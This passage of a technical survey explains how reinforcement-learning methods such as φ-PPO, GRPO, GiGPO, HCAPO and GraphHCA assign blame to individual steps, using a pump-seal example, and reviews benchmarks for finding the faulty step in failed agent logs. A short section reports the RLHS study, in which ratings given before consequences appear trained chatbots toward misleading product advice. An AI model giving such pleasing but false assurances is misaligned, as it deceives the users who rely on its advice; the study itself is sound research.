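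Without noise, several older methods matched or beat φ-PPO. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end in the same observation. Li and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. φ-PPO did best with this noise, all the other methods got worse, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. Over 100 steps, the noise gives the return a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the two branches differ by at most 0.5.

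Fork is closer to the pump example. Only the first of 100 choices determines whether the final reward averages 1 or 0. Every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, φ-PPO succeeded 100% of the time, REINFORCE about 58% and PPO about 5%. Li and colleagues explain that REINFORCE drifts at random and ends up at the right choice about half the time, while PPO's clipping blocks useful updates when the advantages are this noisy. They did not test the other methods on Fork.

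In Combinatorial Lock, every choice matters. At each position the program can move forward for no reward or take a shortcut that ends the episode with slightly less than half the reward at the end of the chain. All programs start with one perfect run in memory, so the problem tests whether they can learn from a success rather than find one. Every older method collapsed by length 15. φ-PPO kept working on longer chains, though less well as they approached the maximum of 25. It also used a replay memory, which repeats the runs whose choices had received the most credit or blame. φ-PPO failed without this replay memory, and PPO failed even with it.

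### Replaying a run with some choices changed

φ-PPO takes a finished run, replaces some of its choices with new ones and plays the run again in a simulator. As long as the replay is in the same state as the original run and takes the same action, the program reuses what happened next. Where the state or the action differs, the simulator draws a new outcome. The original return minus the replay's return measures what the replaced choices contributed together.

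The method divides that difference among the choices using the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project. Suppose a run with a cheap seal and a high pressure setting loses 100. Changing only the seal would have saved 60, changing only the pressure would have saved 20, and changing both would have saved all 100. If we change the seal first, it accounts for 60 and the pressure for the other 40. If we change the pressure first, it accounts for 20 and the seal for the other 80. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so the seal gets 70 of the blame and the pressure gets 30.

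With T choices, the average runs over all possible orders:

φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z and t) − f(Z)]

Here Z is any set of choices that leaves out choice t, |Z| is the number of choices in Z, and f(Z) is the original return minus the average return after replacing the choices in Z.

Changing one choice at a time can miss a cause. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), the source of this use of Shapley values, gives the example of grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Taking away either one leaves the grass wet, so neither seems to matter, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

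In the pump example, each replay chooses the seal again by a coin toss. After a burst with a cheap seal, half of the replays use a cheap seal again and keep the original burst. The other half use a sound seal, with which a burst has probability 0.1. The average return of the replays is therefore 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−10) = −55, which is 45 better than the original return of −100.

| Run | Return | Average return of replays | Credit for the seal |
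|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap seal, burst | −100 | −55 | −45 |
| Cheap seal, no burst | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Sound seal, burst | −100 | −75 | −25 |
| Sound seal, no burst | 0 | −25 | +25 |

The averages are −20 and +20, which are the correct advantages. The irrelevant choices get none of the blame for the burst, because a replay that changes one of them returns to the original state one step later. Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits instead of the original rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

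The blame depends on where the replacements come from. If the program fits the cheap seal nine times out of ten and the replacements follow the same policy, the blame after a burst falls from 45 to 9. If the replacement is always a sound seal, the cheap seal gets −90 after a burst and +10 otherwise. That averages −40, the full difference between the seals, however often the program fits the cheap one.

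A small maze called DoorKey shows the same effect. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. If the baseline is random actions, nearly every step deserves about the same credit, because one wrong step would have spoiled the run. If the baseline is an agent that walks straight towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

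### Would a sound seal have prevented this burst?

The burst rates alone put this probability, the probability of necessity, between 0.8 and 1. The upper limit comes from a formula in *Probabilities of Causation*:

min[P(burst | cheap), P(no burst | sound)] / P(burst | cheap) = 0.5/0.5 = 1

Courts have often held someone responsible for an exposure only if it at least doubled the risk of harm. The lower limit on the probability that the exposure caused the harm, 1 − 1/RR (where RR is the relative risk), is then at least 0.5, so this rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not".

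Li and colleagues' replay rule gives 0.9, because the new outcome does not depend on the original burst. They call this assumption *counterfactual independence*.

Many other researchers assume *counterfactual stability* instead. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that, under this assumption, the outcome stays the same unless the change makes some other outcome relatively more likely. A sound seal makes survival more likely, so no pump can survive with a cheap seal but burst with a sound one. This gives the lower limit of 0.8.

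| Assumption | Probability that a sound seal would have prevented the burst | Blame after a burst | Credit without a burst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual stability | 0.8 | −40 | 0 | −20 |
| Counterfactual independence | 0.9 | −45 | +5 | −20 |
| Upper limit | 1 | −50 | +10 | −20 |

The assumption a program uses makes little difference in training, because training uses only the average, but it changes the answer for someone investigating a particular burst.

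Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over all causal models that fit the known probabilities, instead of choosing a single model. Without further assumptions, these limits are often 0 and 1, and the uncertainty grows over a sequence of steps. So they assume stability and *monotonicity*, which means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay. For the pump, monotonicity alone allows 0.8 to 0.9, and adding stability leaves only 0.8. This seems the most reasonable answer for a seal, since it is hard to see how a better seal could make a pump burst. It may be less reasonable for a drug that helps most patients and harms a few.

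The burst rates usually come from limited data. With 100 runs for each seal, the plausible ranges would be about 0.4 to 0.6 for the cheap seal and 0.04 to 0.16 for the sound one, so the lower limit falls to 1 − 0.16/0.4 = 0.6. The same team's *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) handles both kinds of uncertainty at once. Its method looks for the fewest changes to the actions taken that would have led to a good enough outcome under every model the data allow. This suits the question of blame well. For a burst pump, changing the seal alone would have reduced the expected loss from 100 to at most 40.

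### When luck strikes after an irrelevant choice

In the original pump problem, the program makes no choice at step 100. Suppose instead that it has to log one of two readings at that step, with equal probability, and that the burst comes directly afterwards. The reading has no effect on the pump. But if a replay logs the other reading, the action differs from the original one, so the simulator draws a new outcome. With a cheap seal in place, the new draw avoids the burst half the time.

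| Run with a cheap seal | Credit for the seal | Credit for the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | −38.75 | −18.75 |
| No burst | −1.25 | +18.75 |
| Average | −20 | 0 |

The averages are still right, but after a burst the log entry gets a third of the blame. Rare accidents make this much worse. Suppose the program also chooses the colour of the seal, the state records it, and pumps burst once in 1,000 runs whichever colour is chosen, at a cost of 50,000. After a burst, half of the replays change the colour, and almost none of those burst. The colour therefore gets a blame of nearly 25,000, although the burst was bad luck. Under counterfactual stability, both the reading and the colour would get 0, because neither makes any outcome more likely.

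Li and colleagues defend their assumption on the grounds that it restricts only how the problem is represented and leaves the best policy unchanged. That is a good defence for training, but the method was meant to give the correct credit in a specific run. The paper's opening example has the same problem. In that version of SkillLuck, the coin toss comes after the last choice, and the paper reports zero credit for that choice on the luck branch. The replay rule gives the last choice about +0.19 in a lucky run and −0.19 in an unlucky one, so the zero is an average. The first choice also gets +0.19 in the lucky run but only +0.125 in a successful run on the skill branch, so in these single runs it gets more credit for luck than for skill.

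The replay rule also conflicts with the paper's explanation of why φ-PPO copes so well with noise. According to the paper, the noise cancels because the run and its replay share it. For example, the reward might be 100U + X, where X is the action and U is a coin toss, each worth 0 or 1. If both actions get the same toss, their rewards differ by exactly 1. But the replay rule tosses the coin again whenever the action changes, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 71.

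The same applies to Fork, where changing the first choice changes every later state and so brings new noise at every later step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that replays get new noise once they depart from the original run. If the experiments followed this rule, cancellation can't explain the 100% success rate. Cancellation can explain it if both branches used the same random numbers, but then the method depends on a simulator that can reproduce those numbers.

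### Five criteria for causal credit

Li and colleagues also judge the methods by five criteria. The first three come from the 2025 report, which shares two of its three authors with the new paper.

1. **Admissibility.** An action that did not affect the outcome gets zero credit.
2. **Power.** An action that did affect it gets some credit.
3. **Normality.** If two actions have the same effect, the one whose alternative was more likely gets more credit. Lee and colleagues give the example of a forest fire, where oxygen is a cause but lightning is the better explanation, because oxygen is practically always there.
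4. **Effect scaling.** An action with a larger effect gets more credit.
5. **Efficiency.** The credits add up to the difference between the actual return and the return with every choice replaced.

They apply these criteria to Fork, where only the first choice matters.

| Method | Admissibility | Power | Normality | Effect scaling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD | no | partly | no | partly | no |
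| RUDDER | no | partly | no | no | yes |
| Hindsight credit assignment | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| COCOA | yes | no | partly | no | no |
| φ-values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"TD" here means the final reward multiplied by γ once for each step of delay. Every irrelevant choice gets some credit, so TD fails admissibility. With γ = 0.99, the weights rise from 0.37 for the first choice to 1 for the last. The credits add up to about 63 times the reward, so TD also fails efficiency.

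RUDDER passes the efficiency test because the changes in its prediction add up to the return. It fails the admissibility test because the noise in each reward on Fork also changes the prediction, and the choice made at that step gets the credit or blame for that change.

Hindsight credit assignment gives an irrelevant choice no credit as long as the later state doesn't show which option the program took. But it also gives no credit to the choice that mattered if the later state doesn't show what that choice was, so the method fails the power criterion.

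COCOA passes admissibility because an irrelevant choice doesn't change the probability of any later reward. Its failure on power is harder to justify. If the final reward on Fork is 11, the exact coefficient for the right first choice is about 0.05. The coefficient is small because the noise is large, but it isn't zero, and the resulting credit is correct on average. Later actions have no influence on Fork, so Li and colleagues' general objection, that hindsight methods assess one action at a time and miss the joint influence of later ones, doesn't apply there. The paper's table has two rows for quantile credit assignment, one with exact values and one with learned values. COCOA would probably have done better with a separate row for exact values.

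The most important method left out is the ordinary advantage. For the pump, the exact advantage assigns 0 to irrelevant choices and −20 to the cheap seal. It gives the cheap seal more blame when the policy rarely chooses it, and would give a worse seal even more. It therefore meets the first four criteria in this example and fails only efficiency, because its credit excludes the luck of the individual run.

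The φ-values' perfect score also needs a qualification. The proof for power assumes that a weighted sum with at least one nonzero term can't be zero, but positive and negative terms can cancel. The 2025 report claims only that the criterion holds for almost all causal models.

### What the replays cost

Computing the Shapley value exactly requires considering every possible set of choices, and 99 choices have far too many sets to try. φ-PPO therefore replaces a random set and uses the result to estimate the credit of all choices at once. Suppose a replay of a burst replaces 50 of the pump's 99 choices, including the cheap seal, and the pump holds. With the paper's weights, each of the 50 replaced choices gets about −283 and each of the other 49 about +289. For the irrelevant choices, these amounts cancel over many replays. But on SkillLuck and Fork, Li and colleagues used a single replay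 per run, so irrelevant choices were not guaranteed zero credit in any one run. Part of their theory of why φ-PPO learns quickly assumes exact credits, so it does not fully explain these results.

One replay doubles the number of steps per episode. On Fork, φ-PPO needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, and so half as many steps. On Combinatorial Lock, it used 16 replays per episode, which took 17 times as many steps, and it no longer had an advantage in total steps. Random replacements work poorly on long locks because one wrong choice ruins the episode. If a replay replaces 12 choices with coin tosses, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of keeping the perfect path.

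Like VinePPO, φ-PPO works only where a run can restart from an earlier state. The test problems are small enough to list every state in a table, and Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work. They also chose the problems and the criteria, so the comparison is better evidence of where the older methods fail than of how φ-PPO would perform on other problems.

Shapley credit does work on a larger scale, at least in one form. A different team, Li et al. (2026), used it in *SSVPO* to score the reasoning steps of language models. On seven benchmarks, their method did better than VinePPO and several methods that use only the final score, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6%. It also identified steps with zero credit, which made it possible to shorten the reasoning.

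## Training language-model agents on one final score

Replays take a lot of computation when a language model has to reason at every step before it searches, clicks or runs a command. Most methods for training such agents therefore use only existing runs, each with a single score at the end. Zhang estimates that a run takes 5 to 20 turns and up to 30,000 tokens in the household simulator ALFWorld or the online shop WebShop. In SWE-bench, where the agent repairs real software, a run can take more than 100 turns and 500,000 tokens.

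Most of the experiments below use ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld describes rooms in text and sets tasks such as heating a cup and putting it away, with a limit of 50 steps. In WebShop, the agent has to search more than 1.1 million products and buy one that matches a written request. The usual reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a small penalty for invalid actions.

### GRPO gives a whole run one number

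GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model attempt the same task several times, usually eight in these experiments. It then compares each run's reward R with the mean and standard deviation of the group:

A = (R − mean)/SD

Every step of the run gets this same advantage.

Suppose the pump is run ten times, five with each seal, and three pumps burst, all with cheap seals. The mean return is −30 and the standard deviation is 45.8. GRPO gives −1.53 to all 99 choices in each run with a burst, including the 98 that did not contribute to it. It gives +0.65 to every choice in the other seven runs, including the two choices of a cheap seal that happened to hold. Over many groups, the cheap seal averages about −0.44, which is its true advantage of −20 divided by 45.8, and the credit and blame given to irrelevant choices cancel out. GRPO is therefore a Monte Carlo estimate divided by the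 standard deviation, with the same noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how severe a harm was. If a burst cost 50,000 instead of 100, the ten runs would get the same advantages. When all runs in a group get the same final score, every advantage is 0. If cheap seals burst once in 1,000 runs and sound ones never did, 99.5% of groups of ten would have no burst, and the program would learn nothing about the seals from those groups.

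Zhang describes agents that fell into an "echo trap" under this kind of training, repeating the same safe actions. He treats this as evidence of one failure mode, not of a general law.

### GiGPO compares runs that reach the same state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a second comparison. Several attempts at a task often pass through the same situation, such as standing at the same closed fridge. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, set out the formula. If G is the discounted return from a given step onwards, and μₛ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of G over all steps taken from state s, then

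A_step = (G − μₛ)/σₛ

A = A_run + ωA_step

A_run is the GRPO advantage and ω is a weight, which we can set to 1.

All ten pumps start in the same state, so the cheap seal in a run with a burst gets −1.53 twice, once as the GRPO term and once as the step term. From step 2, GiGPO compares the runs with cheap seals only with each other. Their mean return is −60, so the step term for each later choice is −0.82 in a run with a burst and +1.22 in a run without one. These values average 0 over the five runs, whereas the GRPO term for the same choices averages −0.65. The step term for later choices therefore no longer includes the effect of the seal, but it still depends on whether the run happened to have a burst.

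The comparison also needs matching states. If the state description included every earlier reading, each state would probably occur only once, so the step term would be 0 and the method would reduce to GRPO.

### HCAPO asks the model to look back

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hindsight ratio to language models. Its method, HCAPO, adds the outcome to the prompt after the run and calculates the probability the model now assigns to the action it took. The model only scores existing text, so this step took 8.3% of the training time.

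For an action of n tokens, the hindsight score is

h = exp[(1/5n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, state, outcome)]

The 5 is a temperature that makes the scores more alike. HCAPO divides h by h̄, its mean over the run, and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2:

ρ = clip(h/h̄, 0.8, 1.2)

Q = ργᵏR

Here k is the number of steps left and γ is 0.95. HCAPO standardizes Q within the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful runs, it sets negative corrections to 0 so that hindsight can't lower a step's advantage.

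Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, point out that HCAPO divides by the run's mean score rather than by the action's original probability. This can reverse the credit. Suppose the pump holds with a sound seal, and the program makes each routine log entry with probability 0.99. Knowing that the pump held raises the probability of the sound seal from 0.5 to 0.64, so its true ratio is 1.29, while the ratio for a log entry is 1. HCAPO instead compares 0.64 with 0.99. Even with perfect model probabilities, the seal gets about 0.92 and the log entries 1.00, so the one choice that helped gets the least credit before discounting.

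A more serious problem for studying harm is that HCAPO cannot identify which step caused a failure, though it can use hindsight to decide which steps deserve more credit for a success. A failed run usually has a reward of 0, so Q is 0 at every step, whatever the ratios are. Giving failures a negative reward would change this, but the published experiments use 0.

RELACE scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt and reweights returns by the ratio of the two scores. It then compares the reweighted returns of steps from the same state, as GiGPO does. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the score without the outcome raised success on WebShop from 75.8% to 79.4%. The ratio has no effect on runs with a reward of 0, but the comparison between runs can still give their steps different credit.

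*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* also uses a language model's judgement of finished runs to estimate advantages. On four tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, its method performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning but needed far fewer samples.

### GraphHCA calculates the ratio from pooled runs

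Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get the ratio without asking the model anything. If an action always leads to the same next state s′, and Φ(s) is the probability of success from state s, the hindsight ratio for a success reduces to

h/π = Φ(s′)/Φ(s)

The method credits each step with the change in log Φ, which is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s). If success means that the pump holds, Φ is 0.7 at the start, 0.5 after a cheap seal and 0.9 after a sound one. The cheap seal gets a credit of −0.34, the sound seal gets +0.25, and every later choice gets exactly 0.

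To estimate Φ, GraphHCA merges identical states from all runs in a group into one graph and counts how often the agent took each action. It then solves

Φ(s) = g Σ q(a | s)Φ(s′)

where q is the observed frequency of each action and g is a discount, normally 0.95, which favours shorter routes. Φ is 1 at a success and 0 at a failure. Finally, the method standardizes the credits of all steps that leave the same state and adds the GRPO advantage.

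Despite its name, the method is close to an ordinary critic. With a reward of 1 or 0, Φ is the value of the state, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that the ratio then ranks the actions available in a state by their expected reward. GraphHCA adds a fast way to calculate values from a handful of runs, which took only 0.062% of the running time.

For the ten runs of the pump, with no discount in GiGPO and g = 0.99 in GraphHCA, the total advantages are as follows.

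| Choice | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap seal, pump burst | −1.53 | −3.06 | −2.53 |
| Each later choice, pump burst | −1.53 | −2.34 | −1.53 |
| Cheap seal, pump held | +0.65 | +1.31 | −0.35 |
| Each later choice after a cheap seal, pump held | +0.65 | +1.88 | +0.65 |

Only GraphHCA assigns blame to the cheap seal in the runs where the pump held. Its step term for the later choices is 0, so the blame they still receive comes entirely from the GRPO term.

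With the default settings, however, GraphHCA would miss the seal. It replaces any Φ below 0.01 with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. With g = 0.95, even a certain success 99 steps away has a Φ of only 0.006, so both seals would be scored 0.01. This isn't a problem in ALFWorld, because 0.95⁵⁰ is 0.077, which is above the 0.01 floor. A longer delay needs a higher discount factor or a lower floor.

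Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that values each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average. Success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, about the same as for GraphGPO, an earlier method that scores steps by their shortest observed path to the goal. Best-case scoring is a bigger problem when harms depend on chance. Some pumps with cheap seals hold, so the best case is the same for both kinds of seal, and the cheap one is never blamed.

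### Gains over GRPO

The table gives success rates in per cent for versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Each row uses the GRPO result from the same paper's comparison. The GiGPO figures are those Tan and colleagues took from the original GiGPO paper.

| Method | Parameters | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
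| GiGPO | 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| HCAPO | 7 billion | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | 71.1 | 95.7 | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| GraphHCA | 7 billion | 73.4 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| RELACE | 7 billion | 83.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 |

The gains range from about 7 to 25 points, but the GRPO scores vary a lot too. For the small model on WebShop, they range from 56.8% to 71.4%. That difference is larger than HCAPO's gain, and HCAPO's 68.5% is below the highest GRPO score. The size of an improvement therefore depends heavily on whose GRPO run is the baseline. Baseline differences probably don't explain all of the gains, since every method in the table beats every GRPO result on ALFWorld.

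### What a higher score proves about blame

A higher task score doesn't show that training assigned blame to the right step. An update can also raise the score by discouraging useless actions, reducing noise or making training more stable. Zhang says that GiGPO's gains alone do not show what each step caused, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measures of relevance, not of causal contribution.

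A high score on ALFWorld is weak evidence that a method can trace a late harm. The best reason for doubt is that a much simpler method scores about as well. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight of each step's return according to fixed phrases in ALFWorld's replies. "Nothing happens" lowers the weight, "You open" or "You pick up" raises it, and several steps in a row without progress lower it further. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached 95.3% on ALFWorld, nearly the same as GraphHCA and RELACE. The method still uses the final outcome, but its extra signal contains no information about distant consequences. Fitting either seal to the pump would presumably produce the same reply, so the phrases couldn't help to identify the bad one. ALFWorld evidently rewards methods that discourage actions with no effect.

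HCAPO's evidence on wasted steps is mixed in the same way. Tan and colleagues report that the share of redundant actions fell during training, but they count an action as redundant if its hindsight score is 0.9 or less, so this measure depends on the method's own scores. Run length is a more independent measure, and on WebShop it fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. This shows that the agent wasted fewer steps, which is useful but different from finding the cause of a failure. Tan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave low scores to early preparatory steps that success depended on, such as walking to a place or opening something. They added an optional correction that averages each step's credit with the next one's. It raised the larger model's success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% but made almost no difference to the smaller model's.

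Different definitions of credit can also give different results for the same runs. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares two definitions on 8,000 runs of a task with two scored stages. The second stage's credit is the final score under one definition and the improvement over the first stage's score under the other. The correlation between the two was only 0.38, so at least one must often measure the second stage's contribution poorly.

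### Checking credit against reruns

A direct test of a decision's effect is to rerun the task with only that decision changed. But an ordinary rerun, like φ-PPO's replays, also resamples the random choices that come after the change. A better second search query may then look worse because the agent happened to phrase its final answer badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also describes this problem.

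*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to a search query by rerunning the task with a different query and the same random numbers in later turns. The agents answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the only randomness is in how the model picks its words. The method, TWICE, ties each random number to the turn, line and position where the model uses it, so a longer query doesn't change the random numbers used in later turns. The credit for the original query is the original score minus the rerun's score.

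This reduced the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. Even real reruns, when their luck was independent, gave positive credit to a bad decision or negative credit to a good one more than a fifth of the time. Surio and colleagues also prove that, as long as reruns rarely reverse the true order, the number of reruns needed to find the right sign grows with 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the effect. An effect one tenth as large then takes about 10 times as many reruns instead of 100 times as many.

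A 3-billion-parameter model trained with TWICE answered 42.7% of questions correctly on average over seven test sets, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. CRR, which uses independent reruns and as many tokens as TWICE, reached 40.3%. VinePPO reached 40.8% but generated nearly twice as many tokens as TWICE. TWICE assigned credit with the wrong sign about two thirds less often than CRR but scored only 2.4 points higher, which suggests that task scores respond weakly to the accuracy of credit.

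TWICE can hold only the model's own randomness fixed. Whether the pump's seal fails depends on factors outside the program, and sharing the random numbers behind the program's choices would not reproduce them.

### When denser credit misleads

Assigning credit to individual steps means comparing smaller groups of the same few runs. Li, Zhou and colleagues give an example with eight runs that pass through one state. Seven take action A, of which six succeed, and one takes action B and succeeds. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, GiGPO's step term gives B +0.38 and A an average of −0.05, so one lucky run makes B look better than A.

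The problem gets worse as the model improves, because it then takes its favourite action nearly every time and tries the others only once or twice. In a GiGPO training run, the share of repeated states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28%, and the rewards began to swing late in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues pull each action's average towards the average for the state, using

(nḠ + κμₛ)/(n + κ)

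where n is the number of times the agent took the action, Ḡ is its average return and κ sets the strength of the pull. They also give less weight to states where runs with the same action end very differently. With the small model, this improved on GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With the larger one, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points.

This caution is a drawback when harms are rare. A single burst after an unusual choice may be bad luck, or it may be the only warning the program will get, and the formula moves the estimate towards the average either way.

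*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that over long training, the instability of fine-grained credit may outweigh its benefits over coarser but steadier updates.

When all eight runs of a group fail, comparing their final scores is almost useless. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate whether each step made progress. In one such group, reaching and opening the fridge scored high, and attempts that did nothing scored near zero. These estimates give the agent something to learn from, but a step can look like progress and still cause harm later. For example, fitting a cheap seal counts as progress on a repair even if the seal later fails.

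### Ratings that come before the harm

The final score can miss a late harm, as when the pump's episodes stop at step 80. This happens easily when the score is a person's opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, usually before anyone has acted on them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. When raters judged the advice before its consequences appeared, they rewarded misleading advice. A false assurance that a product has the right feature can please a customer as much as a true one until the product arrives.

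To remedy this, Liang and colleagues simulate what would plausibly happen to someone who followed the advice, and show the rater the result before asking for a rating. They tested this with PPO and with DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. With both methods, the resulting advice served users better than advice from ordinary RLHF, and a study with human participants supported this. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the simulated outcomes can help even if they come from the chatbot's own model of the world, because the rating then depends less on expectations that the chatbot has shaped.

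How much the simulation helps with a risky choice depends on what the rater sees. Suppose the cheap seal saves 10 at step 1. Raters who judge the work at step 80 will always prefer it. If they instead see one simulated future for each seal, up to step 100, and pick the better one, the cheap seal wins whenever it holds and also when both pumps burst, which together makes 55% of comparisons. Most raters would therefore still choose the cheap seal, although it is worse by 30 on average, because picking the better future doesn't capture how much worse a burst is. Showing many futures for each seal, or asking raters for the size of the loss, would correct this. But if the simulator doesn't model the cheap seal's failures, it will show no extra bursts, and the ratings will be as misleading as they were at step 80.

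## Failed agent runs: finding the step that went wrong

An agent's developers often have to explain a failure from the log of a single run. Reading a long log takes hours, so they may give it to a *judge*, a language model that identifies the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the best-known test of such judges, a set of failed runs called Who&When.

The 184 logs come from runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, and they average 22 steps each. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of them, and people designed the system behind the other 58. Three annotators marked the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed, but they worked from the logs, without rerunning any corrected steps.

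The paper tested three ways of prompting a judge. *All-at-once* gives it the whole log. *Step-by-step* shows it one step at a time and has it decide whether each is the decisive error. *Binary search* has it choose which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half. At best, the judge named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but it found the right step much less often. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, put the original step accuracies at 25.5% for the program-built teams and 8.8% for the hand-built system. A rule that always names the last step gets 12% on the hand-built logs.

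### Accuracy on short and long logs

By early 2026, accuracy at identifying the responsible agent had risen to about 77%. The best published step accuracies that Naagarajan and Streif found were 52% and 28% on the two sets of logs, or about 44% over all 184 logs. Training a model specifically for this task also helps. *AgenTracer* trained one with 8 billion parameters, using labels from reruns and from deliberately inserted errors, and it beat much larger general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18%.

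Many wrong answers are within a few steps of the right one. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step prompting found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When logs, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is a loose standard, because that window spans seven steps, about a third of an average log. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that went wrong.

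The decisive error is harder to find in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and the decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end. With the same language model, five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When logs but in only 3% to 13% of the LongRCA Bench logs.

| Method | Right agent, % | Exact step, % | Within five steps, % |
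|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 26.2 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Step-by-step | 22.2 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| Binary search | 23.0 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| FALAT, which traces dependencies between steps | 19.0 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| ECHO, which takes a vote among several analyses | 27.5 | 13.2 | 24.7 |
| RCTA, the team's own method | 51.1 | 24.1 | 37.4 |

RCTA summarizes the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether the error was already in the instructions an agent had received. It is the only method in the table that identifies the responsible agent more accurately than always naming the most frequent culprit for each type of task, which would be right 40.3% of the time.

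Length may not explain the whole drop, since the two collections contain different tasks. Within LongRCA Bench, all six methods did better on the shortest group of logs than on any longer group, but accuracy did not fall steadily after that. RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest.

People also struggle to find the step that went wrong in a long log. When two annotators independently marked the same log, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements, so each log has one official answer, but when a judge chooses a different step, a careful person might have chosen it too.

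### Errors inserted on purpose

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step, but they average only 7.5 steps.

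Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies that scores each step separately, so it cannot check one step against another. It still picked the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95% of the 3,276 logs from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, picked the faulty step 58.8% of the time on the first system.

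In that system, the agent's written reasoning also happens to stop right after the inserted error. Two small language models trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100% because they had learned where the reasoning stops. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the three untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

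A third collection contains both kinds of failure. A word classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. A high score on inserted errors is therefore poor evidence that a judge can explain a real accident. (*AgenTracer* also learned partly from inserted errors, but Who&When tested it on natural ones.)

### Two worlds with the same log

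Better judges can't solve every case, because a log may not contain the answer. The pump example illustrates Zhang's proof that two worlds with opposite average effects can produce the same records. Suppose half of the pumps have cheap seals, but the log doesn't record seal type. A mechanic who can see the seals clamps only the pumps with cheap ones. The log then shows that the mechanic clamped half of the pumps and that no pump burst, clamped or unclamped.

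Two worlds could produce this log. In world A, a cheap seal bursts without a clamp, and a clamp doesn't harm a sound seal. In world B, a cheap seal holds without a clamp, and a clamp makes a sound seal burst.

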